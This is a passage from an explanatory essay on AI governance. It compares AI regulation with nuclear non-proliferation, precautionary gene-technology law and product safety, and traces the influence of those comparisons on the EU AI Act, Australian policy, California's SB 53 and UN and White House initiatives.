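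Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasize that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These explanations are compatible, and the second also applies to AI, because an agency that froze development today would leave American companies ahead and give China a good reason to refuse.

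The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better, though it came 23 years after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them.

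On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The AI bodies that governments have created are far weaker than the IAEA. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* describes two that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence, and the United Nations planned for it to report to meetings of the Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Neither body can inspect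 a company, so the arrangement looks more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than nuclear inspection.

### Does precaution suit AI?

Another dispute, about national law, is whether rules designed for medicines or modified genes suit AI. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that such rules suit generative AI badly. According to AEI, the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and treats the riskiest much like medicines, with strict requirements before they reach the market and monitoring afterwards.

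AEI objects that regulators developed this approach for older AI systems that find patterns in large datasets. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work differently, and AEI prefers separate rules for particular applications. The difference might matter because a company can test one drug on patients with one disease, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot to do.

That is a good argument against relying on one test before release, but a weaker one for dropping precaution, because unpredictable uses can also be very dangerous. Rules for hospitals and banks might not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon at home. The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, so it does not depend entirely on predicting each use.

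In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, a 2025 article on AI in health care, Yusoff makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the AI Act is too friendly to industry because it leaves companies to manage most of the risks of their own high-risk systems and places few requirements on chatbots. AEI and Yusoff both call the Act risk-based, but AEI emphasizes its requirements and Yusoff emphasizes who checks that companies meet them.

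Yusoff would rather that Australia learned from its own Gene Technology Act, which came into force in 2001. It works like this:

1. Using gene technology on an organism brings the work under the law, whatever the final product is like.
2. The work is illegal unless it fits one of four categories, such as licensed work or low-risk work that researchers must report.
3. An independent regulator assesses the risks of licensed work, with advice from separate committees on science and ethics, and consults the public.
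4. The regulator can attach conditions to a licence and continues to monitor the work.

The law can also become less strict as evidence comes in. In 2011 Australia stopped requiring licences for many trials of therapies that use modified human cells, and experts credit the change with attracting trials to the country. This counters the fear that precautionary rules never loosen, though Europe's slow reform of its rules on gene-edited plants shows the fear is reasonable.

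Scale is a bigger problem. By March 2025 the Australian regulator had assessed 944 applications in the two main licensing categories, or about 40 a year. Committees inside universities and companies handled much of the work on nearly 15,000 low-risk projects. Australia has around 650 AI companies, foreign companies also sell there, and many update their products constantly. Yusoff's proposal is more realistic because it would limit the model to health care and put similar committees in hospitals and companies.

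Yusoff admits that the approach would probably curb innovation, but thinks protection should come first. In health care, however, delay can also harm patients. Medicines regulators weigh a product's benefits and risks together, whereas the gene technology regulator does not consider benefits when analysing risks. If an AI tool finds cancers that doctors miss, the medicines model seems a better guide.

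### Which comparisons have influenced the law?

Product safety has had the clearest influence on an adopted law. Hatz, AEI and Yusoff all trace parts of the AI Act to the EU's existing rules on products. AEI also notes that the precautionary principle has been in the EU's treaties since 1992. These sources show that lawmakers reused a familiar legal model, but not that the fights over mad cow disease or GM food made them stricter about AI.

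The Australian government then borrowed from Europe. Its 2023 and 2024 papers cited the AI Act as an influence, partly because similar rules would make it easier for companies to work in both places. An approach designed for ordinary products can therefore spread to AI, and then to another continent, without anyone thinking about an old scandal.

California offers the best evidence that historical cases influenced an AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for Bommasani and colleagues' report in September 2024, when he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. The report's historical cases supported transparency and outside checks on companies' claims. According to *California Reframes AI Regulations*, one lesson was that oil and tobacco interests had misrepresented data. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* lists tobacco and climate change among the comparisons that supported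 early action.

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to a website about CalCompute, the public computing project in the law, the California report informed the law's final provisions. The timing supports this, because the bill's author added the main transparency rules in July 2025, weeks after the report came out.

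The report by Bommasani and colleagues clearly mattered, but nobody has shown that its historical cases changed its recommendations. It also relied on research showing that AI companies disclose too little, a problem Bommasani had been measuring since 2023. That research could have led to the same recommendations without any mention of tobacco.

Some comparisons came after the decisions they support. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Vermeer describes the purpose as keeping an American advantage. Three years later, Hendrycks and colleagues compared chips with uranium, giving another reason for the existing policy.

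In November 2026, the day after asking for a global framework, Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nuclear energy is a poor example, because American support for it has risen and fallen with worries about energy supplies, even after the rules became stricter.

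Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results, and the agreement left open the possibility of making these steps law. The steps resemble the way large companies check their accounts, but this doesn't show that anyone at the White House had past accounting scandals in mind.
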